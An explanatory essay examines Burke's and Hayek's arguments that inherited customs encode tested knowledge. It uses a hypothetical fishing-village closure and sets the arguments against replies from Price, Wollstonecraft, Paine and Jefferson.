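# Burkean and Hayekian arguments that inherited norms encode tested knowledge

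## What does it mean to say that an inherited norm contains knowledge?

An old argument in political philosophy for respecting customs is that they hold knowledge. A norm is a rule that people in a group follow and expect one another to follow, such as queueing, keeping promises or leaving the farm to the eldest child. People learn most of their norms from parents and neighbours, and often cannot say what the norms are for. According to the argument, an inherited norm may still be a better guide than anything a clever person could work out alone, because long experience has shaped it.

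Edmund Burke (1730–97), an Irish-born politician who sat in the British House of Commons for nearly twenty-nine years and attacked the French Revolution in print, based his argument mainly on the accumulated judgment of many generations. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist and critic of central planning, based his mainly on competition between groups living by different rules. The idea that experience can outdo theory is older than both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on conservatism mentions Aristotle as a possible forerunner, because he held that politics has no special experts and that people learn about it chiefly from experience over generations. It dates self-conscious conservatism to the 1790s, when scepticism about reason in politics became opposition to the Enlightenment and the Revolution. The encyclopedia's *Edmund Burke* explains that Burke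 tied his printed speeches to particular occasions but meant them to preserve his thought in a durable form.

### A village that stops fishing

A hypothetical coastal village closes its fishery for two months every spring. Parents teach the closure to their children, and villagers shout at anyone who takes a boat out in those weeks. Nobody knows why the village does it. A newcomer points out that the closure takes up a sixth of the fishing year and proposes to end it.

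The custom has at least four possible explanations. The closure may protect the stock, because the fish spawn in those weeks. It may have served a long-dead chief who wanted the men ashore to plant his barley and punished those who went to sea. Perhaps everyone stays ashore because everyone else does. Anyone who went out alone would get into trouble, but nobody would miss the rule if the whole village dropped it at once. Or the closure may once have protected the spawning fish, which have since moved to colder water up the coast.

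All four are consistent with what the villagers can see, which is that people keep an old rule. The closure holds knowledge that is useful to them now only if it still protects the stock.

To say that an inherited norm contains knowledge is to say that it fits certain facts, and that it does so because of those facts. Suppose a village bans fishing in April, when the fish spawn, and would have banned it in autumn if the fish spawned then. Anyone who follows the rule acts much like someone who has studied the fish. If the chief chose April to suit his barley, the match with the spawning season is luck, however useful. This kind of knowledge differs a little from tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. A skilled fisherman has tacit knowledge of where to cast a net, whereas the villagers may have no feel for spawning and simply stay at home in April.

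### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for keeping the closure runs like this:

1. The norm has lasted a long time.
2. Norms that last have been through a test: people went on living by them in varied conditions while other norms fell out of use.
3. The test tracks something valuable, so good norms pass it more often than bad ones.
4. No individual can rebuild the result by reasoning.
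5. So the norm deserves deference beyond the reasons anyone can state for it.

Deference here means following the norm even where one's own reasoning points the other way. Deferring can itself be a reasoned choice, as Vermeule (2007) shows in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, although he rejects the argument for deference as a guide for judges in constitutional cases. Someone with a series of mathematical problems to solve might do best always to accept the answer of a colleague from the mathematics department, even when that answer looks plainly wrong. The policy gives better results over the whole series, and it rests on a reasoned estimate of who is more reliable.

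The main difficulty is showing that the test tracks something valuable, which depends on the standard of value. Vermeule points out that a judge who cares about welfare and a judge who cares about justice could both defer to tradition without resolving their disagreement. That is true, but each would still need a reason to think that lasting norms do well by his or her own standard, and a rule can keep a village populous without keeping it fair. *The Evolution of the Market*, an essay sympathetic to Hayek, concedes this gap. Markets and anthills are both unplanned orders. Evolutionary processes select whatever is good at replicating itself, and that does not seem an adequate reason to leave something alone.

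One way to narrow the gap is to make a weaker claim. In a 2015 paper, X. Márquez argued only that long-lived basic institutions have probably avoided intolerable results. Kazuma (2017), in *An Epistemic Argument for Conservativism*, set out the reasoning for an online philosophy forum. Institutions endure partly because the people under them accept them, and acceptance depends partly on avoiding outcomes that those people find intolerable. What people find intolerable has some connection with what really is intolerable. If an institution has endured in many circumstances, that is therefore evidence that its results were tolerable, and some evidence that it will cope with unforeseen circumstances. This claim is easier to believe. But as the first reply on the forum suggested ("Nothing is intolerable to the helpless"), it still depends on people being able to act on their dislike.

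The claim that no individual can rebuild the result is easier to grant, perhaps too easy, because a reformer seldom thinks alone. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke contrasted each man's small "private stock of reason" with "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages," a comparison that favours inherited practice. *On the idea of Tolerable Outcomes (Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism V)* (2010) belongs to a series of blog posts which argues that settled practice should instead be compared with other collective practices, such as self-correcting science or the judgment of an assembly or a market. If the newcomer to the village is a marine biologist who can draw on decades of other people's research on spawning, the experience behind the closure has to be weighed against that research. The argument is therefore strongest where no organised inquiry has got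 very far.

### Two ways for knowledge to get in

Experience could shape a norm through aggregation, which pools many people's judgments, or through selection, in which rival norms fail. These processes can go wrong for different reasons.

A norm might contain knowledge by aggregating many people's judgments. Suppose that over the years each fisher considers whether the spring closure is worth keeping, and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that if each of n people independently has a chance p above one half of being right on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as n grows. With p at 0.6, a single fisher is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 fishers about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Vermeule describes and criticises a reading of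 Burke on which a tradition combines judgments in this way, even though the people who made them never met or held a vote.

The result, now called the Condorcet Jury Theorem, holds only if there is a right answer and everyone is answering the same question. The second condition is doubtful when a fisher in 1700 faced different boats, prices and fish from a fisher in 1900. Shared bias also undermines the result, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out. The judgments must also be independent, so fishers may argue with one another and change their minds, but they may not simply copy. Vermeule notes that if nine people out of ten do whatever the tenth does, the group has cast only one vote. He concludes that people who follow a tradition because they trust its wisdom add nothing to that wisdom, which he calls the Burkean paradox.

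If nobody in the village can say what the closure is for, the most likely reason is that nobody has evaluated it for generations. The apparent judgment of many generations may therefore be the opinion of a few early fishers.

Selection can favour a norm without anyone judging whether it works. Suppose a coast has forty villages. Some close their fisheries in spring, when the fish spawn, some close them in autumn, and others never close them. The villages that fish through the spawning season empty their waters, and their people starve, move away or adopt a neighbouring village's habits. After two centuries, most of the surviving villages close in spring. This could happen even if the custom's founders were honouring a sea god. It depends on the villages having different rules, those differences having consequences, and each village passing on its rule more or less intact.

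Gaus and Thrasher (2012), in *Social Evolution*, quote Hayek's claim that rules evolved "because the groups who practiced them were more successful and displaced others." They also note that Hayek thought selection works on the whole order of actions that a set of rules produces, rather than on each rule by itself. A village might therefore prosper because of its boatbuilding or honest dealing while keeping a useless fishing closure.

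Copying ruins aggregation, but it is how selection spreads a good rule. The villagers don't know their own reasons for keeping the closure, which weakens the case for it if that case rests on pooled judgment, but not if it rests on the closure having survived selection. However, selection between villages requires other villages, some of which must fail, while a single isolated village could pool its judgments for centuries.

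Writers on both sides conflate the two. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, distinguished aggregative from evolutionary explanations of unintended order, and argued that the modern conservative use of the invisible hand in politics depends on confusing them. Her aggregative explanations concern separate actions that add up to a pattern, which is broader than the pooling of judgments, but her warning still applies. An account of how a custom arose from many people's choices does not show that the custom then outcompeted any rivals. The distinction may not be perfectly sharp. *Explanations reconsidered*, a reply to her earlier work, maintains that evolutionary explanations of social institutions, where they fit her model at all, are a special class of aggregate ones.

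The labels describe what Burke and Hayek each emphasized, but the two men's positions are less distinct than the labels suggest. Ferejohn (2010), in *The Lure of Large Numbers*, doubts that Burke's position is an obvious case of a "many minds" argument, and describes the selection arguments Hayek relies on as fragile and contested. Vermeule finds that readers can interpret Burke's sentence about the bank and capital of ages in Condorcet's terms or Darwin's. Raeder (1997) argues in *The Liberalism/Conservatism Of Edmund Burke and F. A. Hayek* that both men saw institutions as the product of long trial and error, and that Hayek set out to give Burke's insight a scientific footing.

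### How much follows from a norm's age

Defenders of custom draw conclusions of very different strength from the same premises. The weakest is that a norm's age is some evidence in its favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often good norms last than bad ones. Suppose a newcomer thinks the closure is as likely to be useful as pointless, and that useful closures have a 30 percent chance of lasting two hundred years while pointless ones have a 20 percent chance. Learning that this one has lasted that long should raise the newcomer's confidence that it is useful from 50 to 60 percent. If chiefs and habit preserve pointless closures just as well as healthy stocks preserve useful ones, the two chances are equal and the closure's age is no evidence at all. Even at 60 percent, a decent survey of the spawning grounds would soon outweigh the evidence from its age.

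A stronger conclusion is that age is a reason for caution. This depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how likely it is. If the closure is pointless, the village loses two months' catch a year by keeping it. If the closure protects the stock, the village could lose its fish for good by ending it. A villager who thinks the closure is probably useless may therefore still sensibly prefer to start by opening one bay for one spring and counting the fish that return. The series that includes *On the idea of Tolerable Outcomes (Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism V)* makes the general argument that people can predict the effects of small changes better than those of large ones, and can contain the damage more easily when they are wrong. The series also raises the objection that small changes can pile up and interact until they do great harm, and points out that Plato and Aristotle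 worried about this sort of drift but were quite willing to recommend large reforms.

Caution can also be deadly. The same series retells the political theorist Russell Hardin's case of St Kilda, an island off Scotland where people dressed newborns' cut umbilical cords with a mixture of dung and oil from the fulmar, a seabird. In the mid-nineteenth century, eight in ten infants were dying of tetanus. The recorded deaths run from 1798 to 1891, and by the time antiseptic practice arrived, the population could not recover. Yet a community losing that many children, with no idea of the cause, had some reason to fear that experimenting might make things worse.

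The legal scholar David Strauss, whom Vermeule quotes, takes a position between treating an inherited norm as evidence and treating it as a reason for caution. He says that we owe past practices the benefit of the doubt but may drop one if we are quite confident that it is wrong.

The strongest conclusion is that a norm's age entitles it to obedience. This is modelled on prescription, a title to property or authority that comes from long unchallenged possession. A family that has held a field for long enough owns it, even if the neighbours would farm it better. Likewise, the village's closure would bind people even after a biologist has shown that the fish have gone, at least until the village changes the rule in the proper way. Burke defended the British constitution as prescriptive, though Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings* adds that its legitimacy came from long service to the people's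 welfare, which makes results relevant again. The five steps cannot establish a title on their own, because they concern what a norm is likely to get right, and a title holds whether or not its holder is right. Anyone who wants that conclusion needs a further argument, such as the value of settled expectations.

### Love of the old, and Providence

Some people value old things because they are old, or hold that a tradition is part of who they are and that breaking with it is a kind of self-destruction. Vermeule separates this view from the one that treats tradition as an aid to judgment. The difference would show if the village learned from its archives that the chief invented the closure for the sake of his barley and that the fish spawn in October. A villager who kept the rule for the knowledge in it would lose the reason to keep it, while one who loved it as the village's own way of marking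 the spring would still have a reason.

Burke also had a religious reason for deferring to inherited norms. In Raeder's account, he saw history itself as God's handiwork, a "Divine tactick" working through the growth of particular societies. The encyclopedia entry *Burke, Edmund* goes further and attributes to him the view that God ordained social order apart from the benefits it makes possible. A believer in Providence can appeal to God to explain why the test of time should favour good norms over bad ones. Hayek, an agnostic, avoided any appeal to God in explaining social order, so he needed a worldly process to explain this.

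## Why did Burke defend prejudice and prescription?

Burke defended inherited opinions and institutions in a speech he never gave and in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, the book that made him famous across Europe. In May 1782 William Pitt the Younger asked the House of Commons to inquire into how its members were elected. Some large new towns had no members, some nearly empty old boroughs had two, and people openly bought and sold seats. Burke drafted his *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament* to oppose the motion. His friends probably talked him out of delivering it because they wanted Pitt's support for another bill. His executors published it after his death.

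Eight years later, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke answered a sermon by Richard Price, a Protestant minister outside the Church of England. Price had welcomed the French Revolution and claimed that the English also had a right to form a government for themselves.

### Why keep a prejudice?

Burke used "prejudice" to mean a settled opinion or feeling that a person holds from habit, before any reasoning. Hostility to foreigners and respect for one's parents are both prejudices in this sense. Burke told his French correspondent that the English cherished their old prejudices, and cherished them more the longer they had lasted and the more widely people shared them.

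Burke began from the small stock of reason that each person has. This shows only that people should draw on some other source, which could be a good library instead of custom. So Burke added that general prejudices contain "latent wisdom", meaning good reasons that the people who hold them may not be aware of. He said that thoughtful people look for this wisdom instead of attacking the prejudice, and "they seldom fail" to find it. That should worry a defender of custom, because if people who look for wisdom in a custom nearly always find some, their finding it is weak evidence that it was there. A clever villager could credit the spring fishing closure with saving the fish or with giving families time together, without checking either explanation.

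Burke's third claim is about motivation rather than knowledge. He wanted people to keep a prejudice even after thinkers had found the reason behind it, because a reason alone does little to make people act. Prejudice supplies a motive and a lasting affection. It is also ready in an emergency, when a person who had to work everything out would hesitate. This would be true even if everyone knew what the rule was for. Suppose biologists had proved that the spring closure saves the fish. A fisherman who has read their report may still tell himself, when he is hungry, that a single boat makes no difference, while a neighbour who would be ashamed to be seen on the water in April stays at home.

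But prejudice makes people act just as quickly on bad opinions as on good ones. Burke half admitted this when he wrote that "just prejudice" makes duty part of a person's nature. A prejudice's power to move people therefore counts in its favour only if someone has grounds for thinking it sound. Burke's grounds were its age and how widely it was held. He trusted these because he believed that there are no discoveries to be made in morality, and few in the great principles of government. If he was right, people in 1390 had much the same evidence about how to live as people in 1790, so an opinion's age is no reason to doubt it. If people can learn new things about morality, for instance by listening to those who were previously ignored, an opinion's age counts for less in its favour.

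Burke's main example was the established Church, which he called "the first of our prejudices". He argued that a king who abuses his power has to fear rebels and even his own guards, but when the people hold absolute power, nobody can punish them, and each person's share of the disgrace is too small to feel. Believing that they will answer to God restrains them in a way no human court could. The example also explains why Burke wanted to keep the feeling along with the reason, since a man who supports the Church only because it restrains other voters will not feel much restraint himself.

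### A title that comes from time

In property law, prescription means that long possession defeats even a well-documented older claim. Suppose a man finds papers proving that a neighbouring family's ancestor got the family's farm from his ancestor by fraud. The editor of Burke's speech explains that he can no longer use such papers to claim the farm once the family has held it for the required number of years.

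Burke thought prescription, or title by long usage, the most solid title to government as well as to property. The British constitution's "sole authority", he wrote in 1782, was that it had existed time out of mind. He aimed the argument at reformers who claimed the vote as a natural right. If every man has a right to govern himself, he asked, why did they want to elect only the House of Commons, one third of the legislature, and not the king, the lords, the judges and the bishops as well? These all held their places by long usage, and in his view so did the Commons and its electors. The argument works against a reformer who is content to leave the Crown alone, but a thorough radical could accept the challenge and demand elections for all of them, as Thomas Paine soon would.

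In 1790 Burke used the doctrine of prescription against the National Assembly, the revolutionary parliament of France, which had confiscated the Church's lands. One of its members had argued that prescription could not bind a legislature. Burke replied that in that case no property was safe once it was big enough to tempt a government short of money. He also pointed out that French law had long encouraged people to enter monasteries and had made their good name depend on keeping the rules there. He argued that it was therefore unjust for the law to turn against them suddenly, whatever one thought of monks.

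This second argument is about settled expectations. It can support a duty to respect an institution even if nobody thinks it wise, but not obviously a duty to keep it forever. A legislature could satisfy most of those expectations by paying the monks pensions, or by letting the existing monks stay for life and admitting no more.

Burke also did not think an institution had to begin well. He wrote that long usage "mellows into legality" governments that started in violence. Lucas (1968), in *On Edmund Burke's Doctrine of Prescription*, shows that this view went further than most lawyers had gone, and reads it as an innovation. Canon lawyers and writers on natural law generally required the possessor to have acted in good faith. English legal authorities had usually required, at least in theory, that the possession have a lawful beginning. By the late eighteenth century English judges would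 presume from long use that somebody had once made a proper grant and the document was lost, but an opponent could still try to rebut this.

### A presumption that results can defeat

Just after calling prescription the most solid of titles, Burke added "another ground of authority", which he called presumption. If a nation has long "existed and flourished" under a settled scheme of government, that counts in the scheme's favour against any untried project. This is closer to evidence than a title is, because a title doesn't show that an institution is wise. Unlike a title, a presumption is provisional, and people can revise it as they learn more. It depends on the scheme's age and on the nation having flourished under it.

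Burke treated a constitution's long existence as evidence in its favor because he saw it as a choice made by many generations, not by one day's vote. He thought that the individual is foolish, and so is the crowd when it acts without deliberation, but that "the species is wise" and, given time, almost always acts rightly. This argument seems to rely on pooling many judgments, but people who merely follow others add no judgment of their own. Most people in eighteenth-century Britain also had no vote, so the fact that they lived under the constitution is weak evidence that they chose it.

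Burke then said that the constitution was made by something much better than choice, namely the circumstances, tempers and habits of a people, which show themselves only over a long time. He compared it to a garment that "accommodates itself to the body". On this view, nobody has to judge the whole constitution, so long as people change the parts that cause trouble. In 1790 Burke added that old establishments acquire correctives as they go, much as a ship's crew finds the errors in its reckoning and sails on. This is trial and error within one country. Unlike Hayek's competition between groups, it needs no rivals, but the people an arrangement harms must have some way of getting it changed. Burke also credits "the species" with what is really the experience of one kingdom over five hundred years.

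The speech also shows that the presumption in favor of an old constitution can be rebutted: its age puts the burden of proof on the reformer, who can meet it by showing bad results. Burke conceded that saying a constitution is the same as ever answers only the critic who says it has degenerated. To the critic who says it was always bad, he replied that one should look at its effects: "In all moral machinery the moral results are its test."

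That seems to contradict his claim, a little earlier in the same speech, that the constitution's sole authority was its age. Burke's description of his opponents suggests how to reconcile the two. He divided the reformers into a party that claimed a right and a party that claimed the system worked badly. Prescription rebuts the claim of right, because a title established by long use defeats an older one. But it doesn't show that the system works well, so Burke answered the second party by pointing to results.

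Burke also proposed a rough test. If unequal representation did harm, places with many members of Parliament should be doing better than places with few. He asked whether Cornwall and Wiltshire had better roads, canals and prisons than Yorkshire or Staffordshire, and whether Warwick, which had members, was richer or freer than Birmingham, which had none. He had also travelled through much of the north and west of England, and had heard people complain about a tax on receipts but never about representation. The comparison is sensible, though he posed it only as questions and gave no figures. Its larger fault is that the same Parliament governed all these places. If that Parliament neglected working people everywhere, Cornwall and Yorkshire would suffer alike, and the comparison would show no difference between them.

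The test is also hard to fail. Burke observed in 1790 that political causes often take effect late, so a measure that does harm at first may prove excellent in the long run, and a promising one may end shamefully. He was right, but this lets a defender answer any bad result by asking for more time. Burke did say what he would look for, which was whether the people were "happy, united, wealthy, and powerful". But a country can be powerful without being happy, and its wealth may come from coal rather than from its institutions. The presumption can be rebutted in principle, but Burke never said how much unhappiness, over how long, would rebut it.

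### The living, the dead and the unborn

Price's claim also raised the question of whether the people now alive have the authority to replace their institutions, even if they all agree. Burke denied that they do. He wrote that society is a contract, a partnership in science, art and virtue. These aims take many generations to achieve, so the partners include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. The living therefore may not dissolve it when it suits them, as traders may dissolve a partnership in pepper and coffee.

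Burke drew his idea of a country as an inheritance from English land law, as Pocock (1960) points out in *Burke and the Ancient Constitution*. Under an entail, land passes down a fixed line of heirs, and the present holder may live off the estate but may not sell or ruin it. Burke thought each generation held its country on similar terms. The holders may still improve the estate. Inheritance, he said, "leaves acquisition free", and he pressed for reforms throughout his career.

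Part of Burke's defence is an argument about how knowledge accumulates. If every generation remade the state as it pleased, he warned, no generation could link with the next, and people would be "little better than the flies of a summer". Parents could not tell what to prepare their children for, and nobody would go on studying the law, which he called the collected reason of ages. Experience accumulates only if most of what people have learned stays in place long enough for others to use it. That is a good reason to keep most things steady at any one time, but a weaker reason to keep any particular thing, because children can learn a stable bad rule as easily as a stable good one.

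In Burke's partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn, only the living can speak. They have to decide what the dead intended and what the unborn will need, and a reformer can claim to act for the unborn just as Burke did. For Burke, religion settled the matter. He held that each state's contract was a clause in a greater one that joined the visible world to the invisible, and that only extreme necessity, never the hope of improvement, could excuse tearing the whole social order apart. A reader who does not share his faith can still accept a trustee's duty not to squander what later people will need. That duty would sometimes require the trustee to replace part of the inheritance, as a landlord replaces a rotten roof.

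### France in squares

Burke thought the French had thrown away this inheritance and were designing a state from first principles, which nobody could do well. He considered building or reforming a commonwealth an experimental science that required more experience than any person can gain in a lifetime. He compared natural rights to rays of light that bend as they enter a dense medium, because what people can rightly claim depends on their society. Yet in the 1782 speech he said that to vilify theory would be to vilify reason itself, and that practice is how one finds out which theories are false. His complaint about the English reformers was that learned men had first drawn their theories from the constitution and then accused it of not living up to them.

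The French measure Burke criticized in most detail was the Assembly's plan of September 1789 for electing a legislature. The planners proposed to divide France into 81 square departments, each eighteen leagues by eighteen, and to divide these into smaller squares and finally into 6,400 cantons. They would then allocate seats by territory, population and taxes paid.

Burke first judged the plan by its own principle of equality. A man had to pay the value of three days' labour to vote in his canton and ten days' to sit in the assembly above it, and a national deputy had to pay a mark of silver. Three rounds of election separated the voter from that deputy. In Burke's example, a canton with a busy port might have 12,700 inhabitants and send ten deputies to the district assembly, while two ordinary rural cantons, with 8,000 inhabitants between them, would send six. When the district voted on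 the seats meant to represent territory, the port canton would therefore outvote the two rural ones by ten to six, although it had half as much land.

The port would be underrepresented relative to the taxes it paid. Burke assumed that townspeople each paid a third more than country people, and calculated that rural cantons paying the same total as the port would send sixteen deputies to its ten. But his multiplication has townspeople paying half more, not a third. At a third more, the rural cantons would send fourteen deputies, which still supports his point.

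These are good criticisms, but they do little to support the argument from inherited knowledge. Burke found the faults by arithmetic, and a careful designer could have found them the same way and corrected them. He knew this, and said that a flawless version would only make "a more fair and sightly vision". His criticism of replacing the old boundaries does rest on inherited knowledge. He granted that they had been drawn by accident and were often inconvenient, but people had found remedies for the inconveniences and had got used to them. New boundaries, he argued, would bring new troubles that nobody had yet learned to live with. He declined to name any, because that would take a close knowledge of France which he did not have. This admission fits his theory rather well, but it leaves his best objection without an example.

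Burke judged his own country less strictly. Cornwall elected as many members as the whole of Scotland, but he asked only whether Cornwall was better cared for. He openly defended this double standard, arguing that an old system can be judged by its results, whereas a new one has only its design, which should therefore clearly suit its purpose. That is a fair argument, but it applies only while the system is new. The Assembly had abandoned its plan for perfectly square departments before Burke's book appeared, and France still uses departments descended from the irregular ones it drew instead. They have lasted more than two centuries, so Burke's reasoning now creates a presumption in their favor.

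### Experience, utility or natural law

Scholars disagree about what unites these arguments. Pocock describes the familiar Burke as a theorist of experience. On this reading, a nation's institutions are a record of a very large number of adjustments to circumstance, of which people kept those that continued to meet their needs. Because political reason has only experience to work on, the living can often see an old institution's faults more clearly than its merits. Pocock traces this way of thinking to the English common lawyers of the seventeenth century, but cautions that it may not be the most important side of Burke.

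He also prints an early fragment in which Burke mocked the lawyers for believing that English law was home-grown and had hardly changed, a belief that flattered "national vanity". By 1790 Burke was kinder to them, writing that if they had some of their history wrong, that only proved how strongly the English wished to treat their liberties as an inheritance. He valued the habit of appealing to the past, which did not depend on getting the past exactly right.

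Other readers, including the Victorian biographer John Morley, have stressed utility, and they can quote many passages in support. Burke wanted reformers to work from "patterns of approved utility", and described political reason as a kind of computing that adds and subtracts moral quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the young Burke had already decided that where argument settled nothing, people should go by their natural feelings and by what tended to make them better and happier. Yet he also despised anyone who would weigh a murder against its public benefit. He treated justice as a policy that no government should lightly depart from, a view that does not quite fit strict utilitarianism.

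A third group of scholars bases its reading of Burke on natural law, a moral order that binds every society whatever its customs. When Lucas surveyed the field in 1968, this group, which included Peter Stanlis and Francis Canavan, was larger and better known than the few scholars who looked to the common lawyers. A *Chronicles* reviewer of Canavan's later book traces Burke's attack on the French planners to Aristotle's metaphysics. Burke joked that the planners had thought about substance and quantity but forgotten Aristotle's other eight categories. His references to a primeval contract and an "eternal immutable law" are hard to explain on either of the other readings.

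Prescription, however, is hard to reconcile with a natural-law reading of Burke. Burke called it part of the law of nature and cited the French jurist Jean Domat in support. Lucas replies that Domat's view was more qualified, and that the natural-law tradition generally required good faith, a condition Burke was mostly willing to overlook.

The three readings conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they answer different questions. Burke thought political knowledge came from experience, he judged results mostly by well-being, and he held that neither age nor success could excuse an institution that violated natural law. According to the encyclopedia, general interpretations of Burke tend to pick out one theme and treat it as the whole of his thought, and this criticism seems right. When he prosecuted Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the East India Company, Burke would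 not accept that the passage of time had wiped out the sufferings of the Indians whom Hastings had oppressed, although a belief in prescription alone would have required him to allow that defence.

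## What did Burke's opponents reply in the 1790s?

Burke's *Reflections* drew dozens of published replies, some within weeks. Several writers argued that the dead have no authority over the living, an objection to prescription that would hold even if the dead had been wise. Others objected that much of what the British had inherited was unjust, or that it had never contained much wisdom. Only the last objection directly contests the claim that old institutions hold knowledge. But injustice can also count against that claim if a rule has lasted because it suited powerful people rather than because it worked.

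### Price's sermon

On 4 November 1789, Price preached *A Discourse on the Love of Our Country* to a society that met every year to celebrate the Revolution of 1688, in which the English drove out James II and Parliament gave the crown to William of Orange and his wife Mary. Price argued that the Revolution was based on liberty of conscience, the right to resist abuses of power, and the people's right to choose their governors, "cashier them for misconduct" and frame a government for themselves. If people did not have these rights, he argued, the Revolution would have been a mere rebellion.

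This put Burke in some difficulty because he also admired the Revolution of 1688. He answered that Parliament had changed the succession once, out of necessity, and had then bound the nation to the new line. He quoted its declaration that the people submitted themselves, "their heirs and posterities", to William and Mary for ever.

Price also doubted that old institutions were wise. He said the Church of England's creed and forms of worship dated from more than two centuries earlier, when Europe was just emerging from barbarism, and had hardly changed since. He thought people overvalue whatever is their own, including their country. If so, a nation's affection for its constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is good, since people would feel much the same about any constitution they had grown up with. He also thought nations put up with despots because their rulers kept them ignorant,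 so he did not take long submission as a sign that a government was tolerable.

Price published only a short answer to Burke, on a point of fact. Burke had accused him of exulting in the mob's attack on Versailles in October 1789, and Price replied that he had been talking about the events of July.

### Would the same reasoning protect slavery?

Mary Wollstonecraft published her reply less than a month after Burke's book appeared. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* (1790), she argued that if antiquity deserved the reverence Burke gave it, "the slave trade ought never to be abolished", because earlier generations had approved of it.

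Wollstonecraft made a sharper version of this argument against Burke's complaint that the law had encouraged the French monks and then suddenly turned on them. She quoted the passage in a footnote and pointed out that slave-owning planters could use it against Parliament, since they had bought their estates under laws that allowed slavery. Brahmins could similarly defend caste by saying that it had become bound up over time with many useful customs. She added that almost any vice has done somebody some good.

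Burke could reply that he opposed the slave trade and held that age could not excuse a violation of natural law. But then someone has to judge whether a custom violates natural law before its age can count in its favour, which is close to what Wollstonecraft wanted. She believed that people receive their rights from God, not from their forefathers, so "prescription can never undermine natural rights". Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many old customs fail this test, and how fast to end those that do. In 1780 Burke had drafted a code to regulate the trade and end slavery gradually, which would have spared the planters a shock but kept the people they owned in slavery for longer. An argument from settled expectations favours those who could expect to benefit under the old law. When Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million and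 the enslaved nothing.

The slave trade had lasted for centuries and made many people rich, but its survival did not show that it was just. Slavery is therefore a counterexample to the argument's assumption that lasting norms are usually good, although one counterexample doesn't show that the assumption is usually false.

Wollstonecraft thought that Burke's sympathy depended on property and rank. He wept for the queen of France, she wrote, but not for mothers whose husbands the navy had forced into service, or for poor farmers who faced prison if they killed the game that ate their crops. She had also read his speeches from the winter of 1788–89, when George III went mad and Burke announced that God had hurled the king from his throne. Burke later claimed that everyone in England felt reverence for kings, but that reverence had evidently not restrained him then.

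This is partly a personal attack, and Burke's inconsistency doesn't prove that other people's feelings were mistaken. The attack still matters because Burke treated long-shared feelings as a sign of hidden wisdom. If people learn to admire whoever is rich, their admiration will look the same whether or not the rich deserve it.

### Lighthouses and finger-posts

Wollstonecraft also denied that much judgment had gone into English institutions. Medieval kings granted privileges because they needed money for their wars, and priests won land for the Church by selling relief from purgatory. She compared Burke to a commentator on Shakespeare who finds meanings the author never thought of. This is a good objection to the idea that the constitution pools the wisdom of many generations, but a weaker one to the idea that it survived a process of selection, which doesn't require wise founders. She half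 conceded this when she wrote that "private interest has produced public good".

Burke had also claimed that there were no discoveries to be made in morality. Wollstonecraft answered that people could become much better and happier without new discoveries, by acting on what they already knew. She called habits such as reverence for antiquity "reason at second-hand", meaning that somebody once reasoned and those who inherit the habit rely on that reasoning. She observed that people gladly stop inquiring when they can take an opinion on trust.

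She called experience "the only valuable inheritance our forefathers could bequeath", but wanted it to serve as lighthouses, which warn sailors off the rocks, and not as finger-posts, which point out the road at every turning. In the fishing village, the memory that a neighbouring coast was fished out would be a lighthouse, while the rule that boats stay ashore in April is a finger-post. Her preference is reasonable, because a past disaster usually rules out one course and leaves many others open. But custom tends to hand down the rule and lose the story of the disaster, so a community that wants such warnings has to keep records.

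### Can the dead bind the living?

Thomas Paine, whose pamphlet *Common Sense* had helped persuade the American colonists to seek independence, attacked Burke's use of the declaration to William and Mary. In *The Rights of Man* (1791), he agreed that the Parliament of 1688 could settle the government of its own day but denied that it had any right to bind later generations. He argued that one generation can no more own the next than one man can own another, and that even English parents lose control of their children at twenty-one. In his view, James II had lost his throne for claiming a power that nobody had given him, and Parliament had then claimed the same kind of power over people not yet born.

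Paine thought old laws could still bind the living, but only because the living left them in place: "the non-repealing passes for consent". But he also complained, with some exaggeration, that fewer than one Englishman in a hundred could vote. On that figure, Parliament's failure to repeal a law shows the consent of very few people. Paine saw that a corrupt legislature was unlikely to reform itself, and wanted the nation to elect a special convention to carry out the reform.

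More than a year before Burke's book appeared, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, tried to work out how long a law may bind. In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, he began from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. He reasoned that the dead therefore have no rights over the earth, and that a generation can bind only itself, with the majority binding the rest. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that more than half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. By then, most of the people who could have made a law are gone. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after nineteen years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force".

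The calculation doesn't solve his problem. A man who turns twenty-one the day after the vote has not consented to the law, and must wait nineteen years for his turn to vote on it. That is too long if consent is what makes a law binding, unless silence counts as consent, in which case the law need not expire at all.

Madison's reply restated the reasoning fairly before raising doubts about it. One doubt, as the legal scholar Ilan Wurman explains in the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, was that the dead leave improvements behind, and people who benefit from them owe something in return. But people owe this debt only if what they inherit benefits them, so an enslaved person owes nothing to the founders of the plantation.

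Paine and Jefferson argued about who has the right to decide. Their arguments seriously weaken Burke's claim that past generations have authority over the living, but do little to weaken his claim that inherited norms contain knowledge. The dead could have no right to be obeyed and still have left good advice, just as a doctor may know better than a patient what is wrong without having any authority to command the patient.

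Jefferson's rule might even have made old laws better evidence. A law that ten generations had each re-enacted after it expired would represent at least ten judgments, provided that each generation thought about it, whereas a law merely left in place may represent only one. But under this rule, a good law could lapse because of a passing quarrel.

### How far back should precedent go?

Paine had another argument against antiquity, which does bear on knowledge. He said that people who appeal to the past stop at some convenient point a hundred or a thousand years ago, and that if they went further back they would find the opposite opinion and practice. Those who lived a thousand years ago were moderns in their own time, with ancients of their own, so "portions of antiquity, by proving everything, establish nothing". He illustrated this with Benjamin Franklin's story of a Norman who offered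 to become king of America on the ground that England had once taken its kings from Normandy.

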